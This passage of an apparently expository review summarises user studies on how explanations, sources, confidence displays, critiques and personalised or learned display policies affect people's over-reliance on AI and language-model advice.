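2. If something would prove the answer, such as a path or a passage in a trusted document, show that, and make the places where it might fail easy to see. Let software do any part of the check that it can do reliably.
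3. If the question is which of several answers is best, show the evidence for each serious candidate. Use feature weights or counterfactuals only if the users know enough to recognise an implausible one.
4. Time some users as they do the task alone and as they check recommendations with each display. If checking takes nearly as long as working alone, simplify the display or reserve it for cases where an error is likely.
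5. Test the display against confidence alone, and include right answers with bad explanations and wrong answers with convincing ones. If users don't reject more of the wrong answers, or if they reject too many of the right ones, keep the simpler display.

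## Explanations for language-model answers

Language models usually give reasons for their answers by default, whereas a classifier shows highlights or similar cases with its recommendations only if its designer adds them. For example, a chatbot asked whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo will usually answer and then give a paragraph of supporting facts. The designer can still alter that paragraph, or add something beside it, when the answer may be wrong.

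A language model's explanation can seem just as good when the answer is wrong. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and also why the wrong answer was. It wrote fluent paragraphs for both. People who saw these paragraphs without sources rated how well each one justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

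*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) offers two possible causes. Companies train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also writes one word at a time, so once it has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that justifies it.

This process doesn't ensure that the reasons describe how the model found its answer, but many users assume that they do. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people treated ChatGPT's reasons as at least a partial account of how it works. Three others, all with technical knowledge, firmly rejected the idea, and one of them described the model as "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

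### Sixteen people with ChatGPT

Those 16 people had each just answered three questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They could send it as many messages as they liked and open any source it cited, but they could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13, and people agreed with it in nine. They were, if anything, slightly more confident in those nine wrong answers (6.15 out of 7) than in the 33 right ones (5.97).

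The participants then answered the same questions again with suggested follow-up messages, such as "Explain step by step" and "I think you are wrong. Try again". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so asking for more explanation more often made people surer of their answer than led them to change it.

Contradictions and sources did more to make people reconsider. In one response, ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each city had hosted twice. One participant accepted ChatGPT's calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that the board size was wrong. People had checked sources in seven of the 11 cases where they overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT.

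### An experiment on explanations and sources

To test these impressions, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers and came with a prepared response from an AI called Theta. The eight responses covered every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Participants got no feedback.

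The last two columns below apply the formula for team accuracy to the acceptance rates.

| Theta's response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy if Theta is 50% right | Accuracy if Theta is 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

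People who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible.

When responses had no sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points, multiplying the odds of acceptance by about 1.8. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence for over-reliance is stronger when self-contradictory explanations are excluded. Averaged over responses with and without sources, people accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation, compared with about 73% of those with no explanation.

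Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 points when there was one. They also seemed to raise acceptance of right answers, though not significantly. Their effects on right and wrong answers differed significantly (p = .002), so sources helped people tell the two apart.

Whether to show sources alone or with an explanation depends on how often the model is right. At these acceptance rates, sources alone give better results if the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and the combination does better above that. Most systems in use are presumably right much more often than that, but people might behave differently with a model they knew to be reliable.

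Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, nearly 14 percentage points fewer than when the explanations were consistent (p = .002).

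The contradictions arose by accident, so the answers to the three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a careless slip. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. That would be an adaptive explanation, but it wouldn't help people spot the nine wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

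Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they had links but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had none. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links themselves may not account for the whole difference. The study's links also led to real pages with mostly accurate information. Chatbots have been known to cite pages that don't exist, and a bad link could make a wrong answer look better supported.

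### Estimating how sure a language model is

A system has to identify doubtful answers before it can treat them differently. Developers can estimate how likely an answer is to be right from the probabilities that a model calculates as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a short written answer, the developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". A developer without access to these probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

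Another estimate comes from asking the same question several times. Software groups the responses by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of responses in group k. If ten responses all name the same city, H is 0. If five name one city, three name another and two name a third, H is 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a test of 30 combinations of model and task. On average, semantic entropy was lower for a right answer than for a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

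The weakness of this method is that a model may make the same mistake every time. *SpanUQ* (2026) calls this a blind spot because measured uncertainty is lowest on these confident errors.

Recent models' stated confidence is often too high, but this varies a lot between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, while about 82% of its answers were right. When the evidence was buried, 22 of the 118 answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident on the buried one.

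Expected calibration error treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also uses the average confidence minus the share of correct answers, which is positive for an overconfident model. The difference is about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs. The expected calibration error was 12 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27 for Gemini 3. At the highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was under 1 point for GPT-5.2 but 12 points for Gemini 3.1. Developers therefore can't assume that a confidence threshold that works for one model will work for another.

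Models can still partly predict which problems they will get right, even at the edge of their abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometry. When a conjecture that it settled was compared with one that it didn't, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. This is fairly good, given that the model had picked only conjectures for which its estimate was at least 50%.

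But even with rankings of this quality, withholding doubtful answers means losing many correct ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model with well-calibrated confidence is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it has to discard more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, it would keep at most 37 of the 75 correct ones, along with about two wrong ones. Showing doubtful answers with a warning is therefore an attractive alternative, provided that people can use the warning.

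### How readers interpret doubt in words

Most people never see a model's probabilities, so they have to judge its confidence from its prose. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can do this by showing 301 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each one was right.

With the models' usual explanations, people rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

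In a second round of experiments, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation of about 64 to 115. People adjusted their estimates to the stated confidence. They also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

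Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an adaptive rule by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these judgements, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

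The reason seems to be that the participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

The exact wording of an expression of uncertainty may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

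### Marking the doubtful parts

An answer can be mostly right but wrong on one point, so a single warning for the whole text may be too coarse. Villavicencio and colleagues tested finer warnings on 192 people, who each judged eight answers to difficult medical questions. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of doubt, and another saw one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, and the last saw the less certain words shaded in red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

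| Doubt shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. People who saw a percentage for each step did fewer web searches and opened fewer links than those who saw no uncertainty display, so the percentages seem to have replaced some of their own checking.

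Marking doubtful words increased agreement, possibly because most of the text stays unmarked and readers take the unmarked text as reliable. *SpanUQ* warns of this danger and advises against any design that implies someone has checked the unmarked parts. The probabilities of single words are also a poor guide to facts. A word may get a low probability only because the model could have used a synonym, such as "big" for "large", and a false date may get a high one.

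The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the quality of the estimates, because each display used a different method to measure doubt. The word display used the model's probabilities, while the other two used percentages the model generated as text. Better estimates might give better results at any level of detail.

### Persuasive reasons

If longer explanations win people over, explanations that a model writes to persuade might do so even more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half whether people earned above a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant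 made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four versions (p = .44), although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI more when they saw explanations. The increase was clearest with the neutral explanations (p = .03). The extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

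In an exploratory analysis, people's acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. This could explain why accuracy stayed flat, but so could a lack of statistical power. If the AI was right 70% of the time and people accepted 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect.

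Persuasion may also have done harm. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those with neutral explanations, but only 22% to 24% of those with persuasive ones. This difference was not significant either. People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations always argued for the model's actual prediction and came as a single text, so the findings don't extend to deliberate deception or to a chatbot that keeps arguing.

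### Evidence beside the verdict

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. The paper gives the full account of the experiment on explaining uncertainty that appears in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The researchers asked participants how much they relied on the AI and also recorded whether participants used each verdict, right or wrong.

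The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI labeled each claim true or false and gave a certainty level, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two documents the AI had used. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

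The explanations of the AI's uncertainty pointed to places where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim or each other. The group with no explanation saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

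The explanations did not significantly change which verdicts people used. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these percentages, is about 1.0 in all three groups, so people were equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Those with explanations did this while opening fewer documents, which suggests that the explanations saved them some reading. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less.

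The uncertainty explanations were sometimes poor. In one, the words "will 'never generate'" were treated as support for the windmill claim, although they came from a headline that denied a professor had ever said such a thing. One participant described some of the AI's output as "very contradictory and confused". A better method of explaining uncertainty might therefore help more.

People looked at the evidence far more often here than in the experiment with Theta. Overall, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. A document that opens on the same screen takes less effort to check than a link to a website, and people may also have felt that checking facts called for more care.

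Participants' low use of the AI's wrong verdicts is harder to interpret. In early trials, people read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers stopped asking them to choose between "true" and "false" and had them choose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research. Participants lost nothing by asking for more research, and they never had to find the right answer themselves. They could also all see the evidence, so the researchers couldn't measure how much it helped. The study used only eight claims, so a few unusual ones could have shaped the results.

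### Critiques

In a critique, a model looks for faults in an answer that it or another model has written. A good critique fits the case closely because it tells the user which sentence or step to check. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find faults in summaries they would otherwise have overlooked. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. The model caught more bugs than paid reviewers but also reported some that weren't there. People working with the model reported fewer of these false bugs than it did alone.

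*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested what a critique should contain. GPT-5 answered questions about a fictional company's documents, and each answer was given up to two deliberate faults, one that contradicted the documents and one that the documents didn't support. GPT-5 then checked every sentence against the documents and flagged the suspect ones. Twelve people used the answers to complete quizzes and could open the documents at any time.

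Participants' accuracy was 78.1% without flags, 84.4% when the interface highlighted suspect sentences in one colour, and 87.5% when it used different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences. Accuracy was 86.9% when a short written reason accompanied each flag. Highlighting helped, but the written reasons had no measurable benefit, though with only 12 participants a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Participants still tended to rank displays with more information as more useful.

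They also opened the documents less often when they had written reasons, about 9 times per 20 answers, compared with 12 when they had only the coloured highlights. The statistical evidence for this is weak, but some participants said the reasons let them answer immediately. They may have treated the reasons as a substitute for checking.

Highlighting probably worked better here than the red shading did on medical questions because the flags came from a comparison with documents that showed what was correct. The flags were also very accurate. GPT-5 flagged all 104 inserted faults and only 19 of 501 sound sentences, so about 15% of its 123 flags were false. This was an easy test because GPT-5 had also written the faulty text. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the labels on some answers. People scored 78.6% on those and 90.0% on answers with correct labels, though the questions differed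 between the two sets.

The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how many sentences are faulty. In this experiment, 17% were. If the same checker read 1,000 sentences of which only 1% were faulty, it would flag the 10 faulty sentences and about 38 sound ones, so roughly four in five flags would be false. As models make fewer mistakes, critics have to flag far fewer sound sentences to remain useful.

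Other tasks produce more false alarms. *ACT as Human* (2025) used models to criticise the labels in six datasets and sent the suspicious ones to people for review. Correct labels sent for review made up about 5% to 15% of each dataset, which was still better than choosing labels at random. When GPT-4o criticised its own labels for a set of about 50,000 images, 2,805 correct ones were sent for review, compared with 4,866 for a random choice.

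A critique can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. For *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), one of the researchers read 25 model-written critiques of plans for tables comparing scientific papers. Six were too generic to be useful, five contained factual errors, and five looked right at first but relied on bad reasoning. The last kind is the most troublesome because a user would have to work through the argument to reject it.

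Users can also over-rely on a critic's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked sentences on which a model had low confidence. When they saw the model's judgement with either its evidence and reasoning or a confidence figure, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences that the model had misjudged. It may be better for a critique to point to the passage that conflicts with the answer and leave the verdict to the user.

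Another option is to show more than one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a form of help called Top-2 on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions that the AI had got right. On the 76 that it had got wrong, where people most needed help, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant. The display did no measurable harm.

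## Changing the explanation to suit the user

The displays described so far depend on the case, the task or the model's confidence, so two people see the same thing for the same case. But the same warning can help one of them and harm the other. Suppose a model recommends an answer with 60% confidence, and the system warns users to rely on their own judgement instead. Ignoring the model raises accuracy by ten percentage points for a user who gets such cases right 70% of the time, but lowers it by ten for one who gets them right 50% of the time.

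People also differ in how willing they are to think a case through. Psychologists measure this with a questionnaire on "need for cognition", the tendency to take on mental effort voluntarily. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people had to click a button to see an AI's advice. Those with high scores clicked it 52% of the time and those with low scores 21%. Some users will therefore see little of the advice if they have to request it.

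The explanation should also depend on how much the user trusts the AI. A warning may protect someone who is about to accept a recommendation without reading it, but it's the wrong thing to show a user who already distrusts the AI and is about to reject good advice.

### Comparing the user's chances with the model's

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated how likely each user was to be right on each case and compared that with the model's confidence. Participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age and occupation. The researchers couldn't just ask people how sure they were, because in a small test people's confidence bore no relation to their accuracy. They used this procedure instead:

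1. The user answers 20 cases without help.
2. Software fits a decision tree to those answers and turns it into if-then rules that imitate the user.
3. The user corrects any rules that don't match how they decide.
4. For each new case, the software finds the ten most similar cases in the training data, applies the rules to predict what the user would have answered, and checks those predictions against the true answers.

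The user's estimated chance of being right is then

estimate = (1/10) · Σ [w · k + (1 − w) · 50%], with w = 2 / (2 + d)

Here k is 1 if the predicted answer to a similar case is right and 0 if it is wrong, and d is the distance between that case and the new one. The further away a similar case is, the closer its contribution moves to 50%, the score for guessing.

Suppose all ten similar cases are at distance 1, so that w is 2/3, and the user's rules get eight of them right. The user's estimated accuracy is then 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 50%, or 70%. If the model's confidence is 60%, the system should favour the user, who will be right in 61% of disagreements if the two make mistakes independently. If a second user's rules get only five of the ten right, that user's estimated accuracy is 50%, and the system should favour the model. With a fixed confidence threshold of 70%, the system would have advised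 both users to doubt the model.

Ma and colleagues tried three ways of acting on the comparison:

| Display | When the user is more likely to be right | When the model is more likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct display | Recommendation, both estimates, and a sentence favouring the user | Recommendation, both estimates, and a sentence favouring the model |
| Adaptive workflow | User answers first, then sees the recommendation | User sees the recommendation straight away |
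| Adaptive recommendation | Feature weights only | Feature weights and recommendation |

In the experiment, 289 people each judged 20 cases, and the model was right on 70% of them. People working alone scored 72.1%, and people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence scored 72.0%. Scores were 75.8% with the direct display, 76.7% with the adaptive workflow and 75.4% with the adaptive recommendation. All three averages were higher than those of the model and of people working alone, but only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than showing confidence (p = .027; for the other two, p = .078). Its gain of 4.7 points over the confidence display is about one extra right answer in 20.

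The improvement came mainly from people accepting wrong advice less often. There was little room for improvement when the model was right, because unaided people already gave the same answer in 80% of those cases. When the model was right but unsure, people who used the adaptive recommendation did worse than those who saw the confidence figure. Ma and colleagues suspect that users who often saw no recommendation got used to deciding without one.

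The estimates were rough. In a preliminary test with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 80.7% of their answers, only slightly more than the 77.5% for the software's own rules, so the third step may not be worth the user's time. When only the person or only the model was right, the comparison picked the right one 76.4% of the time, versus 66.7% for a 70% confidence threshold.

With the direct display, 23% of users doubted the estimate of their ability and 25% said they ignored it. One objected that the AI "did not actually know about me". The adaptive workflow avoids this reaction because it never shows users the estimate.

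The method suits tasks with a handful of facts that people can turn into rules. Writing rules for how a radiologist reads a scan would be much harder. The method also assumes that the user's skill stays the same. That was reasonable in an experiment that gave no feedback on these cases, but it would not be at work, where people learn.

### Adapting to trust

A user's trust in an AI can change within minutes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason had each participant solve 30 problems with an AI. For each problem, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

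Graduates answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Working alone, the graduates were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The simulated AI was right on 71% of the problems. In a second version of the science task, it was overconfident and was right on 64%.

The researchers first measured how trust affected reliance without adapting anything to the user's trust. They looked only at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

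These figures pool cases from all the doctors, so they partly reflect differences between trusting and sceptical doctors, not just changes in each doctor's trust. If most of the variation is between people, a system could choose a setting for each user at the start, without having to track their trust from case to case.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested two rules. When trust was below 5, the system added three or four sentences that GPT-4o had written in advance to support the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For a boy diagnosed with acute laryngitis, for example, it added that pain in one tonsil might mean tonsillitis.

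When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13–31% across the three settings, and accuracy rose by 10–19%. When trust was high, the counter-reasons reduced over-reliance by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20%. The paper does not say whether these are percentage points, but they probably are. Using the two rules together gave the best overall results in both settings with a calibrated AI.

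Showing the same kind of reasons on every problem worked less well. Always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate overall, and in the science task with the calibrated AI, it increased under-reliance when trust was low. Always showing counter-reasons made trusting users of the overconfident AI do worse than with no reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see supporting reasons see more misleading ones and stop believing them, and that people who always see counter-reasons look at them less closely.

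Another possible explanation is that the AI's reasons change users' trust, so the low-trust moments in one group are not comparable to those in another. Someone who still distrusts the AI after reading its reasons on every problem may be unusually hard to persuade. Comparing all disagreements, whatever the level of trust, avoids most of this difficulty. On that measure, the adaptive rules still helped in almost every setting, but the gains were necessarily smaller because many of the cases got no extra reasons. The researchers ran no significance tests on these overall gains.

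Part of the effect of counter-reasons may have come from a forced wait. Users could not answer for 15 seconds when supporting reasons appeared, and the same may have applied to counter-reasons. A ten-second pause without any reasons also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

### A test with a real language model

Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, and 30 people in each group. The model answered every question ten times. Its recommendation was its most common answer, and its confidence was the share of responses that gave this answer. The supporting reasons came from a response that gave this answer, and the counter-reasons came from a response that gave the other answer.

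| Measure | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements. But if all ten responses agree, there is no counter-reason to show, so a trusting user gets no warning about a high-confidence error.

The rule also treats high trust as a problem however accurate the AI is, though Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a concern if the AI is much more accurate than the user. If an AI is right in 90% of its disagreements with a user, reducing over-reliance by 14 percentage points, as in this test, would be worthwhile only if under-reliance rose by less than about 1.6 points. Designers would have to raise the upper threshold for a better model or drop the counter-reasons altogether.

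The evidence on doctors is thin. Each condition had 20 doctors, all working with a simulated AI, and most conditions had fewer than ten with enough low-trust or high-trust cases to include in the person-by-person results. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a doctor might wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis or never get one.

A working system would need to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the record of each session, using measures such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. The best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with people's own trust ratings. No method scored above 0.5 on F1 for detecting moments of high or low trust. F1 combines the share of those moments that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct, so a method could score 0.5 by finding half of the moments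 and being wrong in half of its detections.

For now, the system would have to ask users to rate their trust. Asking did not seem to change people's behavior much, since participants switched to the AI's answer in 48.6% of disagreements when they had to give a rating and 49.9% when they didn't. But few doctors would want to rate their trust after every patient.

### Learning a policy from past decisions

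Ma and colleagues wrote their display rules by hand, as did Srinivasan and Thomason. Reinforcement learning can derive such rules, called a policy, from data on what worked. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses records of earlier decisions, so the system doesn't have to experiment on people while they are relying on it.

Buçinca and colleagues applied this to a task in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The designer has to define three things. The state is what the system knows before it chooses a display. Here it consisted of the user's need for cognition (high or low), the concept that the question tested (one of four), whether the AI was right, the user's record on that concept, and their score on three questions at the start. This makes 64 possible states. The actions were to show nothing, an explanation without the recommendation, both together,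 or a button that revealed both. The reward was

r = (1 − λ)·p + λ·d

where p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answer a question on the same concept correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 makes the system care only about accuracy now, and setting it to 1 makes it care only about what the user learns.

The researchers recorded 142 people answering 24 questions each with randomly chosen displays. An algorithm called Q-learning then went through the records and kept a score, Q, for every action in every state. After each recorded decision, it updated the score:

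Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate, α, sets how far one decision can move the score. The term with γ adds the value of the best action in the next state, s′, so the system can accept a worse result now for a better one later. For the accuracy policy, γ was 0, so this term was also 0.

In a state where the AI is wrong, all the scores might start at 0.50, with α at 0.1. In one record, a person in this state saw the recommendation with its explanation and answered incorrectly, so r is 0. The new score for that display is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.50), or 0.45. In another record, a person saw nothing and answered correctly, so the score for showing nothing rises to 0.55. The policy would now show nothing in this state. The algorithm went through the records 200 times, reducing α as it went, and then chose for each state the display with the highest score.

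With γ at 0, this is close to picking the display with the best average result in each state. There were 3,408 recorded decisions for 256 combinations of state and display, or about 13 for each, and only about seven where the AI was wrong. Many of the policy's individual choices must therefore have depended partly on luck.

### What the learned policy achieved

Buçinca and colleagues tested their policies on 316 people and then on another 964. In both experiments, the accuracy policy produced significantly more correct answers than always showing the recommendation and explanation. In the second, it also beat both choosing displays at random and always showing only the explanation. One group in each experiment achieved complementary performance. In the first, people with a high need for cognition scored 75% with an AI that was right 71.4% of the time. In the second, people with a low need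 for cognition scored 77% with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

However, the policy's input included whether the AI was right, and it mainly learned to hide wrong advice. No system in use could have this information, and one that did could correct its answer. The researchers call the simplification unrealistic and say they made it to avoid confounding factors. If the policy used a confidence score instead, it would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice, and nobody has tested how much of the benefit would remain.

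Even with perfect knowledge, the result was well short of what was possible. The people who scored 75% had scored 59% alone, and they would have reached 88% if they had accepted every correct recommendation and scored 59% on the rest of the questions.

It is also unclear whether the benefit came from adapting to the user. The accuracy policies for people with a high and a low need for cognition did not differ significantly (p = .10). The learning policies did differ, but they were less successful. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but the second experiment did not replicate this result.

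People with a low need for cognition who saw only the explanation learned more than people who also saw the recommendation, but they also over-relied more. They may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing, although researchers had generally assumed that people who over-rely haven't thought about it. If they did find it convincing, hiding the recommendation, as Ma and colleagues did in one of their displays, does little to prevent over-reliance when the explanation makes the recommended answer obvious.

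### Learning about one user at a time

A policy learned from other people's decisions may not suit a new user. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) learned a policy from scratch for each person while that person worked. They used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that uses the details of the case to choose a display, checks whether the user answered correctly and adjusts its next choice. Unlike full reinforcement learning, it does not account for how a display affects later cases.

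The version that worked best used the user's own answers to similar cases to estimate their error rate with each kind of help. It then chose the kind with the lowest estimated error rate, after adjusting the estimates to favour kinds it had rarely tried. For example, a user who had done well alone on foreign policy questions but badly on biology questions would begin to see the model's answers only for biology.

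In a study of 80 people, Bhatt and colleagues tested a policy that learns which kind of help to show each user. In one task, 30 people identified animals in pictures, some of them deliberately degraded. They saw a model's prediction, a summary of expert opinion or neither. The researchers made the model reliable for deer and cats, and the experts reliable for horses and frogs. The learned policy led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed display, and fewer than a policy based on what worked for most people. But each group had only five people, and the researchers had built in the differences that the algorithm was meant to learn.

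In the other, less artificial task, fifty people answered exam questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, some with answers from an early language model. The learned policy beat working alone, but it was no better than always showing the model's answer, because most people did better with the model. However, the policy often hid the model's answers to mathematics questions, where the model was weak, from people who were good at mathematics.

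Personalisation can help only if different people need different displays. The animal-picture task was designed so that they did, but such differences may become less common as models come to outperform most users in most subjects. The algorithm also needed 60 to 100 cases per person, with the true answer available after each one.

Srinivasan and Thomason raise a further difficulty with bandits, which rely on users reacting to a display tomorrow as they did today. Each success or failure changes a user's trust, and so changes how they react next time.

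### Testing users for over-reliance

Another option is to directly measure over-reliance, the behavior the system is meant to change. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people's rate of over-reliance stayed stable through a session, but personality questionnaires hardly predicted it. The same research group therefore looked for a quick way to measure it during use.

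In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines for as many sick aliens as they could. Some of the puzzles were "probe questions", on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Two well-chosen probes were enough to predict with over 90% accuracy whether someone would be in the more or the less over-reliant half of the participants.

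A good probe should be easy, so that only people who aren't checking the advice are likely to follow it when it's wrong. On a hard puzzle, almost anyone might follow wrong advice.

The researchers then used data from their earlier study to design a different policy for each group. The policy for over-reliant people withheld the recommendation when the AI was uncertain. The policy for the others could still show uncertain recommendations, because this group tended to check them, and ruling out a wrong answer could help them find the right one quickly. In a second experiment, over-reliant people were more accurate with the policy designed for them. The other group did about equally well with every policy.

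This is a more convincing case for personalisation than need for cognition, because the groups responded differently and a system could realistically identify them. The system only needs to know how uncertain the AI is on the current case, not whether the AI is right. The probes are a problem because nobody should give a doctor wrong advice about a real patient. A hospital could use past cases with known outcomes instead, but doctors might check more carefully if they realised they were being tested.

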